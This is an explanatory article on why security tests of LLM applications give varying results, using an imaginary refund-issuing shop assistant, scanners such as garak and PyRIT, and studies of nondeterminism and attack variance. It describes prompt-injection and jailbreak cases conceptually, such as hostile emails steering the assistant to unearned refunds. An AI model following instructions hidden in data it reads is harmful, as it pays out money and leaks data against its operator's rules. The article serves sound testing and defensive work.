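# Why security testing of AI applications is hard to evaluate: varying applications, varying attacks and the meaning of a pass

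## What a security test of an AI application consists of

Security testing of an AI application means attacking it to learn what an outsider could make it do. These applications run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which take in text and produce more text. Companies now connect these models to their own data and business systems. Practitioners often call this testing red teaming, a term that came to computer security from the military. People do some of it by hand, but much of it runs automatically, using open-source or commercial products that send hundreds or thousands of attacks and return a report that includes a percentage.

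How useful the percentage is depends on how the test produced it. To show this, we follow one imaginary test from start to finish and use it as the example throughout.

### A shop assistant under attack

A web shop has an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up orders and can issue refunds. Its developer wrote instructions for it to answer questions about deliveries, stay polite, and refund an order only if it belongs to the person writing and the warehouse has logged the return. When an email arrives, a program combines these instructions and the email into one text and passes it to the model. The model produces either a reply to the customer or a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up an order or issues a refund. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model produces a reply. A security test targets the whole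 application, including the model, the instructions, the order database, the refund tool and any filters around them.

The developer's rules and the stranger's email reach the model as one run of text, and the model predicts what comes next. Joining them creates a weak spot because current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, as David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A prompt injection is text from a user or an outside source that exploits this to make the target follow instructions its developer did not intend. For example, the sender of an email has carried out a prompt injection if the model takes a passage in it for an instruction and the assistant refunds an order that nobody returned. David C's example is a recruiter's system that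 scores CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction in the CV. He calls this form indirect, because the attacker has no direct access to the system and relies on it to process something the attacker wrote.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it is meant to refuse. For example, someone might get the shop's assistant to write a phishing message, which the model's maker trained it to decline. The two overlap in practice, but they run into different defences. This assistant ordinarily issues refunds, so the request itself gives a model no reason to refuse, and the refund is wrong because of a fact in the warehouse records.

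### One test, in four parts

The tester first chooses goals, each of which is one thing the attacker tries to make the target do. Four examples are refunding an order that nobody returned, revealing another customer's address, quoting the developer's instructions to the sender, and writing a phishing message.

Then the attacker, which can be a list, a program, a language model or a person, supplies a hostile email aimed at one of the goals. The target acts on the email and may look up an order, pay out money, send a reply, or do several of these. The email and everything the target does in response make up one attempt.

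The judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. For the refund goal, a simple rule can compare the payment log with the warehouse's record of returns. For the phishing message, a person or, often, another language model has to read the reply. A judge that sees only the reply can wrongly count an attempt as successful, because an assistant may write that it has refunded the money without having called the refund tool.

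Last, the product adds up the scores and writes a report. One complete execution of the test, with all its goals and attempts, is a campaign. With ten attempts per goal, an invented campaign against the shop might end like this:

| Goal | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Refund an order that nobody returned | 10 | 3 |
| Reveal another customer's address | 10 | 0 |
| Quote the developer's instructions | 10 | 1 |
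| Write a phishing message | 10 | 0 |

The usual summary is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or goals that the judge counts as successful. Here 4 of 40 attempts succeeded, an ASR of 10%. But the attacks achieved 2 of the 4 goals at least once, an ASR of 50%. Both figures are correct, so readers need the denominator to know what a reported ASR measures. Neither figure shows that the costly goal, the refund, succeeded in 30% of its attempts. In its survey of 23 testing tools, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) similarly complains that summary numbers compress the variation between individual prompts and responses, and that a reader who has only the summary cannot check it.

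garak, a free scanner that NVIDIA maintains, divides the work in much the same way. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, describe probes, which send the attacks; generators, garak's term for the targets; detectors, which score the responses; and a final report. According to NVIDIA's project page, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, a probe's result is marked FAIL if even one response shows the unwanted behaviour, with the failure rate beside it. The refund goal above would thus get a FAIL whether the attack succeeded once in ten attempts or all ten times. garak sends each prompt ten times by default, according to the page for version 0.15.0, so a row that counts 840 responses may cover only 84 different prompts. According to AppSec Santa, a site that lists security tools, garak has also computed confidence intervals for its success rates since version 0.14.1. These ranges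 indicate how far chance alone could have moved the figure.

### Fixed lists and attackers that are themselves models

Testing products differ most in the attacker they use. A fixed-list scanner sends attacks prepared before the test, in order, regardless of how the target responds. A model-driven tester uses a language model to write each attack, usually after the model has read the target's response to the previous one.

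garak, which reached version 0.17.0 in September 2026, is the standard example of a scanner with a fixed list, and CSET classes it as such. The label fits most of it. Many of its probes follow a set plan, as Derczynski and colleagues say themselves, adding that this can make an audit brittle and that it covers only a limited part of what a person could type. For that reason they included adaptive probes as well. One of them has a language model hold a conversation with the target and react to its answers, though NVIDIA describes this probe as a prototype that runs on a small fine-tuned model and pursues only toxic output.

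*Multi-Turn Attacks*, a page in the documentation for Microsoft's Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT, version 1.1.0 in early October 2026), describes the basic loop. An attacking model generates a prompt, the target responds, and a scorer judges the progress. This repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit on the number of turns. Against the shop, the attacking model would receive the refund goal, write an email, and write a follow-up based on the assistant's reply. The attacking model works best without content moderation, because otherwise it may refuse to write the attacks. In one example on the page, the model under test also judges its own responses, which is convenient in a demonstration but a poor idea in a real test.

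PyRIT does not fit its label perfectly either. It can also send a predetermined sequence of prompts, and Microsoft's *PyRIT* overview lists a graphical interface for attacks carried out by a person. "Fixed-list" and "model-driven" therefore describe how somebody ran a test, and the product's name alone is not enough to tell which kind of test it was. The same is true of commercial products that include PyRIT, such as the AI Red Teaming Agent that Microsoft (2025) offers in its Foundry service.

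If a scanner sends the shop's application the same 40 emails on Monday and Friday and the results differ, the target or the judge must have behaved differently. A model-driven tester sends new emails on Friday, so the emails could also explain the difference. But a fixed list is less relevant to the shop, because a general-purpose list won't include an email about its rule on warehouse returns unless the tester adds one. A published list also becomes less useful over time, because defenders can work to score well on known attacks without becoming any safer against new ones, a worry that Derczynski and colleagues raise about benchmarks in general.

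Tests also differ in what they count as one attempt. PyRIT reports a whole conversation as one result, success or failure, along with the number of turns. In a conversation of up to ten turns, the attacker has up to nine chances to change approach. If that conversation counts as one attempt and a single email from a list also counts as one attempt, the two success rates measure different things.

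A newer kind of product automates even more of the work. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, present one from their company, Dreadnode. The operator states a goal in ordinary language, and an AI agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scorers, then runs the campaign and reports the results. They claim that this cuts weeks of work to hours. Because the agent does the choosing, the attacks, and possibly the judge, can also differ from one campaign to the next without anyone having decided that they should.

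### What is different from testing for SQL injection

Readers who know conventional security testing will recognise this outline and may expect the results to behave the same way. The obvious comparison is SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases, and the flaw arises when a program inserts a visitor's input directly into a query, so that the database can execute part of the input as a command.

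Suppose the shop's website has this flaw in its order search. A tester types a crafted input and the page lists every customer's orders, so it is clear without a judge that the attack worked. The next day, the same input brings up the list again. The developer then switches to parameterised queries, which keep the input separate from the command so that the database engine can never interpret it as an instruction. The tester tries a third time and gets nothing. Conventional software also has erratic flaws, such as those that depend on timing, but testing usually goes this way, and three tries are almost enough to show that this search field had the flaw and that the fix worked.

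A hostile email might get a refund three times in ten. If the developer rewords the assistant's instructions and the tester sends the email once more without getting a refund, that is weak evidence of a repair, because the email would also have failed seven times in ten with the old instructions. Even ten failures in a row would occur about 3% of the time with no improvement (0.7 multiplied by itself ten times, if the attempts are independent). The email's success is reproducible as a rate, but finding the rate takes repeated attempts. SC Media, a trade publication, therefore goes too far when it concludes that standard methods make reproducible exploit development impossible. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's own testing, recommends testing at scale partly because it lets a team allow for the variability of the models and estimate how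 likely a failure is.

There is also no counterpart to the parameterised query inside the model. David C thinks it quite possible that there never will be, and recommends safeguards outside the model. If the shop's refund tool itself checked the warehouse record and blocked any refund without a logged return, no email could get the model to issue an unearned refund through that tool. A tester could examine the check like any other ordinary code. For goals that no such check covers, the tester has only the success rate to go by.

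### Three questions for one report

The shop's staff will probably want to learn three things from the report, and they need different things from the test.

Judging whether the assistant is secure enough depends on every part of the test. The attacker has to match the skill and patience of the people who might really write to the shop. CSET defines a threat model as a description of the system, its weaknesses and the people who might exploit or stumble on them, and warns that each tool has one built in, which may differ from the customer's. The target has to match the live assistant, including its instructions and refund limit. The judge has to count what actually hurts the shop. Someone also has to decide how much harm is tolerable, because a campaign can't determine that. A 30% success rate on refunds could do more harm with no cap than with a cap of €20 per order.

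To find out whether the last change made the assistant less secure, the shop needs two campaigns, one before the change and one after, with the same attacker, judge and number of attempts. Realism matters less here, because the shop can still discover with forty stale emails that a new version of the instructions has broken something. A judge that misses a fifth of successful attacks will distort the comparison little if it misses a fifth both times, but a change in how the assistant phrases its replies may alter the share it misses. The main difficulty is variation between runs. If the unchanged assistant allows 4 successful attacks on Monday and 7 on Tuesday, then 7 after a change is not evidence that the change did harm.

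A security test can be used to evaluate the testing product, meaning its attacker and judge. The success rate is not enough for this, because it also depends on the target. A low rate may mean a sound assistant or a weak attacker, and a high rate may mean a strong attacker, a vulnerable target or a lenient judge. Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of about 85% against Llama Scout, a model from Meta, but a buyer cannot tell from that figure how much is due to their product and how much to Llama Scout. To separate the two, an evaluator has to run several products against the same target and compare their findings with known flaws, such as ones planted for the purpose, as benchmarks for conventional scanners do. The shop's own assistant is a poor target for such a trial because the shop does not know what its flaws are.

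## Why the same attack gets different answers from the same application

In the last section, a hostile email got a refund from the shop's assistant three times in ten, although the email and the shop's code stayed the same. Four things inside the target can make the result vary: the random choice of each piece of text, the arithmetic on the server that runs the model, the data the model reads along with the email, and changes that the model's provider makes. A tester can fix some of these and record others. For the rest, the tester can only repeat the attack and average the results.

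### A weighted draw for every token

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the model then selects the next token at random, weighted by these probabilities. The model adds that token to the text and computes new scores from the longer text.

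A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. If token *i* has score *z_i* and the temperature is *T*, the token's probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. A small *T* widens the gaps between the scores, so the top token takes almost all of the probability. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

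Suppose the shop's model has read the hostile email and only two tokens could plausibly come next. "Sorry", which begins a refusal, has a score of 2.00, and the token that begins a call to the refund tool has a score of 1.15.

| Temperature | "Sorry" | Refund call |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 1, this email gets a refund three times in ten. The two responses start from the same probabilities and diverge at one token. The model computes everything afterwards from text that contains that token, so a reply that opens with "Sorry" will probably go on to refuse. Real responses can branch in many places, and an assistant can also apologise and then give the refund.

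A lower temperature makes the assistant more predictable, but not necessarily safer. For a second email, the refund call scores 2.00 and "Sorry" scores 1.80, so the assistant issues a refund 55% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) varied the target's temperature between 0 and 1 for jailbreaks against five open models. The attack success rate changed by up to 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. They mention an evaluation set of only ten prompts, where one changed verdict moves the rate by ten points, so much of that change may be noise.

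A tester who controls the calls to the model can often set the temperature. Some systems also accept a random seed, a number that makes the random-number generator produce the same draws each time. But not every provider offers these settings. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, so the study ran it three times on the same task, writing test cases for 43 software requirements. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements. In a security campaign, the overall success rate can likewise stay steady while the result changes for the one attack goal that would cause a financial loss.

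### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature 0, a model no longer picks its words at random, so the same email should get the same answer every time. On hosted models, which run on a provider's servers, it often doesn't. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 prompts ten times each to two of Anthropic's models at temperature 0. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts were harmless questions and small tasks, because sending jailbreaks would have broken the provider's terms of service. The test therefore measured how often the wording changed, but not how often an attack's outcome would.

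Computers round most fractional numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. A model's scores come from a huge number of such sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

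When Horace He repeated the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs the models, the results were identical down to the last bit. The computations that produce a model's text also rarely depend on which of the GPU's many cores finishes first. He therefore thinks that the common explanation for the varying answers, that cores finish in an unpredictable order and add the numbers in that order, is mostly wrong.

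His own explanation is server load. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. The shop's email can get slightly different scores because more people are using the same server. The server would produce the same output if it received the same set of requests, but no single customer controls that set.

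At temperature 0, a tiny change in the scores matters only if the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied. It could reverse the order of scores of 1.501 and 1.500, but not of 2.00 and 1.15. Such ties can be rare but have large effects. In his main experiment, Horace He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature 0. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". After 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different answers, and the most common one had appeared 78 times.

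When He replaced the relevant computations with versions that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. These versions are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds with the better of his two deterministic set-ups. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs also affect the answers, so a team that runs its own model can remove this source of variation if it also keeps the hardware the same. A team that rents a hosted model usually can't see or record the batch size or the hardware, so it has to average results over repeated runs.

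For a security test, whether the model refuses or complies matters more than how it words the response. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. He used five random seeds at each temperature, and a language model sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, 13% to 24% of the requests got different labels across seeds at temperature 1, and 5% to 12% did at temperature 0.

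The figures for temperature 0 overstate how much of the variation comes from the model, because the judge sometimes gave different labels to identical responses. For one model, Qwen 2.5, this accounts for at least 9 of the 81 requests whose labels changed. Qwen 2.5's five responses at temperature 0 differed somewhere in the text for 82% of the requests, but the label changed for only 9%. Most changes in wording therefore didn't affect the label, at least for these small models and plain requests. Attacks that a tester has refined until they barely work may leave the model more evenly balanced between complying and refusing.

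The same rounding also affects output at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the probabilities of individual tokens shift with the hardware and the batch size, enough to change the generated text when the temperature is above zero. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 moved less. In an ordinary live application, though, the random choice of tokens probably matters far more than rounding. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated everyday prompts to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs at temperature 0 and 99% at temperature 0.7. This is a small preprint on older models, and it counts any change of wording as a difference, but the gap is very large.

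### What else the model reads

The model receives the email along with the order record that the shop's assistant looks up, and that record can change. If the warehouse logs the return between Monday's campaign and Friday's, the same email requests a refund that was unearned on Monday but is legitimate on Friday. The assistant should then pay it, and a judge that still counts the payment as a successful attack is wrong.

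Attacks can also change the data that later attempts depend on. Suppose the first of ten attempts succeeds and the order system marks the order as refunded. The other nine may then fail because there is nothing left to refund, so the measured success rate is 1 in 10, even though the attack might have worked three times in ten on a fresh order. Conversation memory causes a similar problem. If the assistant keeps each customer's earlier messages, the model's input for the tenth attempt also includes the nine strange emails before it. An assistant that searches the shop's help pages may also find a different passage after somebody edits a page.

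Developers of ordinary software know this problem well. The AI Alliance's *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism* describes the standard solution, a test double, which is a stand-in for a component whose behaviour varies, such as a fake database that always returns the same order. The shop can similarly restore the same orders and clear the assistant's memory before each attempt, and use a saved copy of the help pages. Of the four sources, a tester can fix this one most completely.

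A company can keep its own filters unchanged, but not the ones that providers put around their hosted models. Monteuuis and colleagues list fixed rules, classifiers built on language models, and content moderation among these filters, and note that providers do not publish how they are designed. From outside, a message blocked by a filter can look the same as one refused by the model. If the tester doesn't know which happened, a change in the filter will look like a change in the model.

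Testers should log whatever they can't hold constant between attempts. For each attempt, the log should contain the full text the model received, including retrieved passages and tool results, as well as every tool call and any message from a filter. Without this log, nobody can tell afterwards whether the assistant paid because of the email or because the order record had changed.

### When the provider changes something

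The shop's code can stay the same for months while the provider updates the model behind it. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that such updates change a model's behaviour even at temperature zero, but doesn't measure how often or by how much. The provider can also change a filter, so an attack may stop working without any change by the shop, and a later filter update may make it work again.

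Running more attempts doesn't correct for drift. A thousand attempts on Monday will give a precise success rate for Monday's model, but that rate may no longer apply if the provider replaces the model on Wednesday. Random variation between attempts averages out within a campaign, whereas an update shifts every later attempt in the same direction.

Some providers offer dated versions of their models, and a company can name one in its code so that the application doesn't move to a new version automatically. This solves only part of the problem, because the provider will usually retire the dated version at some point, and the filters or servers may change even while the model version stays the same. When testers can't keep these conditions constant, they can at least record them. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), written for researchers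 who face the same problem, recommends reporting the model version, the configuration, the prompts and the parts of the system around the model. A security test should also record the date and time of each attempt, since they may be the only way to connect a sudden change in the results with an update that the provider announces later.

To compare two versions of the shop's assistant, the tester can also attack both during the same hours, alternating between them. If the provider changes the model partway through, the change affects both versions.

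### How small differences grow over several steps

In He's experiment, the answers first split at the 103rd token, and by the end there were 80 different answers. The study of numerical sources reports a related effect in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. Rounding differences in the first few tokens can change the reasoning that follows and sometimes the final answer.

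Results can vary even more when an application has tools, because a different token can lead the model to retrieve different data. Suppose the hostile email mentions an order number. In one run, the assistant searches by that number and finds one order, which has no return logged. In another, it searches by the customer's name and finds three orders, one of which the customer had returned. The model confuses that order with the one in the email and issues the refund. The outcome depended on the choice of search, even though that choice didn't look like a security decision.

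Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly this can build up. Assume that an assistant takes *n* steps to handle an email and that each step has probability *q* of going the same way as in the previous run. If the steps are independent, the whole run repeats with probability *q* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(same path) = qⁿ

If *q* is 95%, an 8-step task repeats 66% of the time and a 20-step task repeats 36% of the time. If *q* is 99%, the 8-step task repeats 92% of the time.

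The formula describes the path, which can change without changing the outcome. For example, an assistant that searches by name may correct the mix-up by searching again by number, so both runs end in a refusal. The steps are also not independent in practice. For these reasons, the formula can't predict how much a success rate will vary. It does explain why a tester who replays a successful attack on a long task may see it fail early, at a step unrelated to the attack.

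### The case for freezing everything, and against it

A tester can remove this variation by setting the temperature to zero, running a copy of the model with deterministic software, replacing the databases with test doubles and never updating anything. The same email then gets the same answer on Monday and Friday.

Thomas Dullien, a security researcher, argued in September 2026 that software engineering relies on a determinism that language models remove. The AI Alliance's account of testing shows how developers rely on it. If a function always returns the same value for the same input, a test that passed yesterday fails today only because somebody broke something, so developers can change code quickly and trust their tests to catch mistakes. The unpredictable parts of ordinary software are usually at the edges, where developers can replace them with predictable stand-ins during tests. In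 an AI application, the unpredictable part is the model at the centre, and replacing it would remove the thing being tested.

Dullien's argument applies less to the code around the model. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, from the security consultancy NVISO, notes that input validation, authentication and similar parts remain deterministic, so traditional tests still work for them. A check inside the refund tool would be one such part. Martin Fowler's *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development* observes that software engineers are unusual among engineers in working with deterministic machines. It notes that structural engineers build in tolerance for factors they can't measure, and that software engineers may now have to do the same.

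A developer who wants to know why an attack worked needs to reproduce it, which is much easier if the target is frozen and gives the same answer each time. A frozen target also makes it easier to check that a change to the order lookup has not altered anything else. NVISO accepts a fixed seed and temperature zero for regression runs, which check that a new version has not broken what worked before, but adds that the model can still violate policy or be manipulated, so its behaviour still needs testing.

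The frozen result can mislead people about the security of the live assistant. With the scores from the table, the hostile email never gets a refund in the frozen test at temperature 0, but it gets one 30% of the time if the live assistant runs at temperature 1. The attack would then work within two tries about half the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%).

Repeating an attack adds no information if the seed and data stay the same and the software is deterministic. Every attempt produces the same response, so the result of ten attempts is always 0 out of 10 or 10 out of 10, and the ten attempts amount to one observation.

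Testing at temperature 0 also distorts comparisons between versions of an application. Suppose the developer rewrites the assistant's instructions, and the score of the refund call rises from 0 to 1.80 while "Sorry" stays at 2.00. At temperature 1, the attack's success probability rises from 12% to 45%, a serious loss of security, but at temperature 0 the test shows no refund before or after the change. The test can also exaggerate a trivial change. If the refund call's score rises from 1.95 to 2.05, the success probability at temperature 1 rises only from 49% to 51%, but the result at temperature 0 changes from never issuing a refund to always issuing one.

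The AI Alliance advises in a footnote that larger tests of a whole application should also remove nondeterminism, except where it is a crucial part of what they test. That exception covers a test of how often customers can get unearned refunds. A sensible compromise is to freeze what would otherwise distort the count, such as the order records and the assistant's memory, and to leave the temperature, the model version and the filters as customers get them. The tester then sends each attack many times. If one succeeds, the developer can load the logged orders and messages into a frozen copy to find out why, although the frozen copy may well refuse the same attack.

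## Why the attacks themselves vary from run to run

Even if the shop restores its order records and clears the assistant's memory before each campaign, Friday's result can differ from Monday's because the attacker sends different emails. How much the emails differ depends on who or what writes them.

### Four kinds of attacker

| Attacker | What changes between campaigns | What a tester needs to repeat the attacks |
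|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Nothing | The list |
| Program that alters a list at random | Which attacks it picks and how it alters them | The list, the program and its random seed |
| Language model | The wording, the approach and often the number of messages | A saved copy of every attack |
| People | All of that, plus their skill, their patience and what they remember from last time | A saved copy of every attack |

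A program that alters a list of attacks at random adds variation, but the tester can remove it by reusing the random seed. Reusing the seed is not enough if the program uses the target's responses to choose which alterations to keep, because those responses vary and can lead to different attacks.

Attack success rates can vary more from run to run when attacks are altered at random than when a language model writes them. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) compared several ways of attacking applications through the documents they retrieve, with five runs for each method and new attacks in every run. The attack success rate had an average standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the mean) of 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points for three methods in which a language model writes the documents, and 4.2 points for a method that swaps tokens at random and keeps the swaps that help.

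Attacks can vary more when a language model plans the whole attack. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models attack a server with three deliberately weak services, 100 times each. The server was ordinary software with known flaws, so most of the variation came from the attackers. Depending on the model, 25 to 85 of the 100 runs broke into all three services. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did so 56 times, and its 100 runs followed 98 different sequences of attack phases, although its temperature was only 0.3. A single run with that model would have had a 44% chance of missing at least one of the three flaws.

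A fault in the attacker can make the target look safer than it is. In Erdem's study, overloaded servers at Anthropic cut short 39 of the 100 runs by Claude Sonnet 4, and an earlier draft of the paper counted these failures as safety refusals by the model. In a campaign against the shop, the same outage could be logged as a series of failed attacks. The log should therefore record errors and refusals by the attacking model separately from attacks that the assistant resisted.

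Human testers can think of attacks that no list contains, but few companies can hire them often enough to measure how much their results vary. In Help Net Security's *Training an AI agent to attack LLM applications like a real adversary*, the security company Novee, which has an interest in the claim because it sells an automated alternative, says that most organisations can bring in skilled testers only once or twice a year. A second test by the same person also isn't a clean repetition, because the tester remembers what worked the first time.

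### When the attacker reads the answers

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker writes each message after reading the target's last reply, so two runs that start with the same message can differ from the second message on. In one run, the assistant might ask for an order number, and the attacking model supplies one. In another, the assistant might refuse straight away, and the attacking model changes the subject.

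This can be written as two random draws that take turns. If *x_i* is the attacker's *i*-th message and *y_i* is the target's reply, then

x_i ~ Attacker(goal, x_1, y_1, …, x_{i−1}, y_{i−1})

y_i ~ Target(x_1, y_1, …, x_{i−1}, y_{i−1}, x_i)

where "~" means "drawn at random from the responses that this model might give to this input". Each draw becomes part of the input for all later draws, so a chance difference in either model's text can change what both of them write afterwards.

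The formula for repeated paths from the last section, *qⁿ*, shows how much harder a run is to repeat when a second random system is added. If the target replies five times and each reply has a 95% chance of going the same way as before, all five do so 77% of the time. Adding five messages from an equally steady attacker lowers this to 60%. *Agentic Security* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to explain why two customers got different numbers of findings when they rescanned unchanged code. It argues that taking random decisions away from the model helps far more than lowering the temperature. For example, an ordinary program can set the order of the goals and the maximum number of messages, so that the attacking model only writes the messages.

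Saving the conversation doesn't solve the problem. If the tester resends the attacker's old messages, the second message may answer a question that the assistant hasn't asked this time. The tester can instead give the assistant the whole saved conversation, including its own old replies, and have it write only the last reply. That is repeatable, but it measures only how often the attack succeeds once the conversation has reached that point. Suppose an attacker gets that far in 20% of conversations, and half of those end in a refund. The whole attack succeeds 10% of the time, but replaying the last step gives a success rate of 50%. After an update, the new version of the assistant might never have written the old replies.

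Measuring how much a whole conversation varies requires running it again from the start. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) did this three times for each of three target models in two scenarios. The standard deviation of the attack success rate ranged from 0 to 11.5 points, averaging 7.1. The paper attributes all of this variation to the attacker's random choices. That would be right only if the targets always gave the same responses to the same conversation, and hosted models often don't, even at temperature zero. Three runs are also very few. For example, runs of 10%, 10% and 20% would give one of the reported results, a mean of 13.3% with a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

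### Separating the attacks from the target

Single-turn attacks are easier to study because a tester can save them and send them again word for word. Let *R* be a campaign's success rate and *A* the set of attacks it uses. The variance of *R*, which is its standard deviation squared, then splits into two parts:

Var(R) = E[Var(R|A)] + Var(E[R|A])

The vertical bar means "given", and E stands for the average. Var(R|A) is how much the success rate varies when the tester sends the same set repeatedly, and the formula averages this over all the sets the attacker might write. This average, which can be called the replay variance, comes from the target, and also from the judge if the judge can score the same response differently.

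E[R|A] is one set's average success rate over very many replays. Some sets are stronger than others, and the attack variance, Var(E[R|A]), measures how much these averages differ. It is zero for a fixed list, because there is only one set.

To estimate both, the tester has the attacker write several sets, saves them and replays each one. Here are invented results for four sets of 40 emails, each sent five times:

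| Set | Successes out of 40, in five replays | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 5, 4, 2, 6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8, 10, 7, 9, 6 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5, 7, 6, 8, 4 | 6 | 2.5 |

The replay variance is the average of the last column, about 2.1. The four means (4, 8, 2 and 6) have a variance of 6.7. Part of that is due to chance in the replays, because the mean of five replays has a fifth of the replay variance, or 0.4. Subtracting this leaves an attack variance of about 6.2. Adding the attack and replay variances gives a total of 8.4, so roughly three quarters of the variation between campaigns comes from the attacks. Four sets are too few for a precise estimate, but the same method can be used with forty.

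A tester who had only set 3 would see between one and three successes in every run and report a steady rate of about 5%, although the attacker's average over the four sets is 12.5%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the same two sources of variation in tests that put questions to a model instead of attacks. It points out that repeating a fixed set of questions cannot directly measure the noise from the choice of questions.

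The table also suggests that the emails within a set have something in common. If the attacker had written every email independently, the number of successes in a campaign with new emails would have a variance of about 4.4 (40 × 0.125 × 0.875), but the observed variance is almost twice that. This could happen if the attacking model picks one idea early and bases all 40 emails on it. Asking it for 400 emails in the same campaign would then help little, because they might all depend on the same idea, and the tester would learn more from ten separate campaigns of 40.

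In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had a model write 384 attacks and sent each one 50 times, for a total of 19,200 attempts. Many attacks had success rates close to zero, while another group succeeded much more often. A single attempt can easily put an attack in the wrong group, since strong attacks sometimes fail and weak ones sometimes succeed. The attacker, target and judge were all GPT-4o at temperature 1, so the exact pattern may not hold for other combinations.

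### Snyk's 300 scans of the same code

The best-documented commercial repeatability study covers a related task, model-driven code review, in which a model reads an application's source code and lists possible flaws. The results show how much a language model acting as the tester can vary when its input stays the same, but they don't measure how much an attack campaign varies, because the model doesn't attack a running application or receive responses from one.

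*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) scanned ten small JavaScript applications five times with each of six configurations, for 300 scans in total. Five configurations were Claude models with different settings. The sixth was Snyk's own conventional scanner, Snyk Code, which gave the same results every time. The researchers used Snyk Code's 44 findings as the reference list and sorted the models' findings by whether they matched one of them.

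| | In all five scans | In only one scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings that matched the reference list | 134 | not given | 158 |
| Findings outside the reference list | 22 | 80 | 161 |

The totals count a finding once for each configuration that reported it. When a model found an issue on Snyk's list, it found it in every scan 85% of the time. Half of its other findings appeared in only one scan.

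How consistently a finding appears across scans is not a reliable guide to whether it is real, as two examples from the study show. In one application, all 25 model scans wrongly reported an SQL injection in a function that only prints the query and never runs it. In another, all 25 reported an SQL injection that Snyk's scanner had missed, and Tal and colleagues think it is probably real. The reference list comes from Snyk's own product, so a finding outside it isn't necessarily false.

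Findings outside the reference list also varied widely between configurations. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced only 5, all of which appeared in more than one scan, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60, of which 37 appeared in only one scan. Yet Sonnet's overall agreement with the reference list had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points. A customer who watched that score would have thought the tool very steady, even though the developers got a different list of problems to check after each scan.

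### Fixed lists or adaptive attacks

A fixed list is better for comparing two versions of the shop's assistant, because it has no attack variance. But, as the first section explained, a general-purpose list misses the shop's own rules and loses value with age. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models released within a year of a set of test conversations from February 2024 already had near-perfect scores on it. An attacking model trained on the targets' responses still found failures in newer models. It succeeded in an average of 45%, 19% and 77% of cases on three tasks, where the fixed conversations found few failures or none. Only one of the three tasks was jailbreaking, and the attacker needed a few thousand queries to the target.

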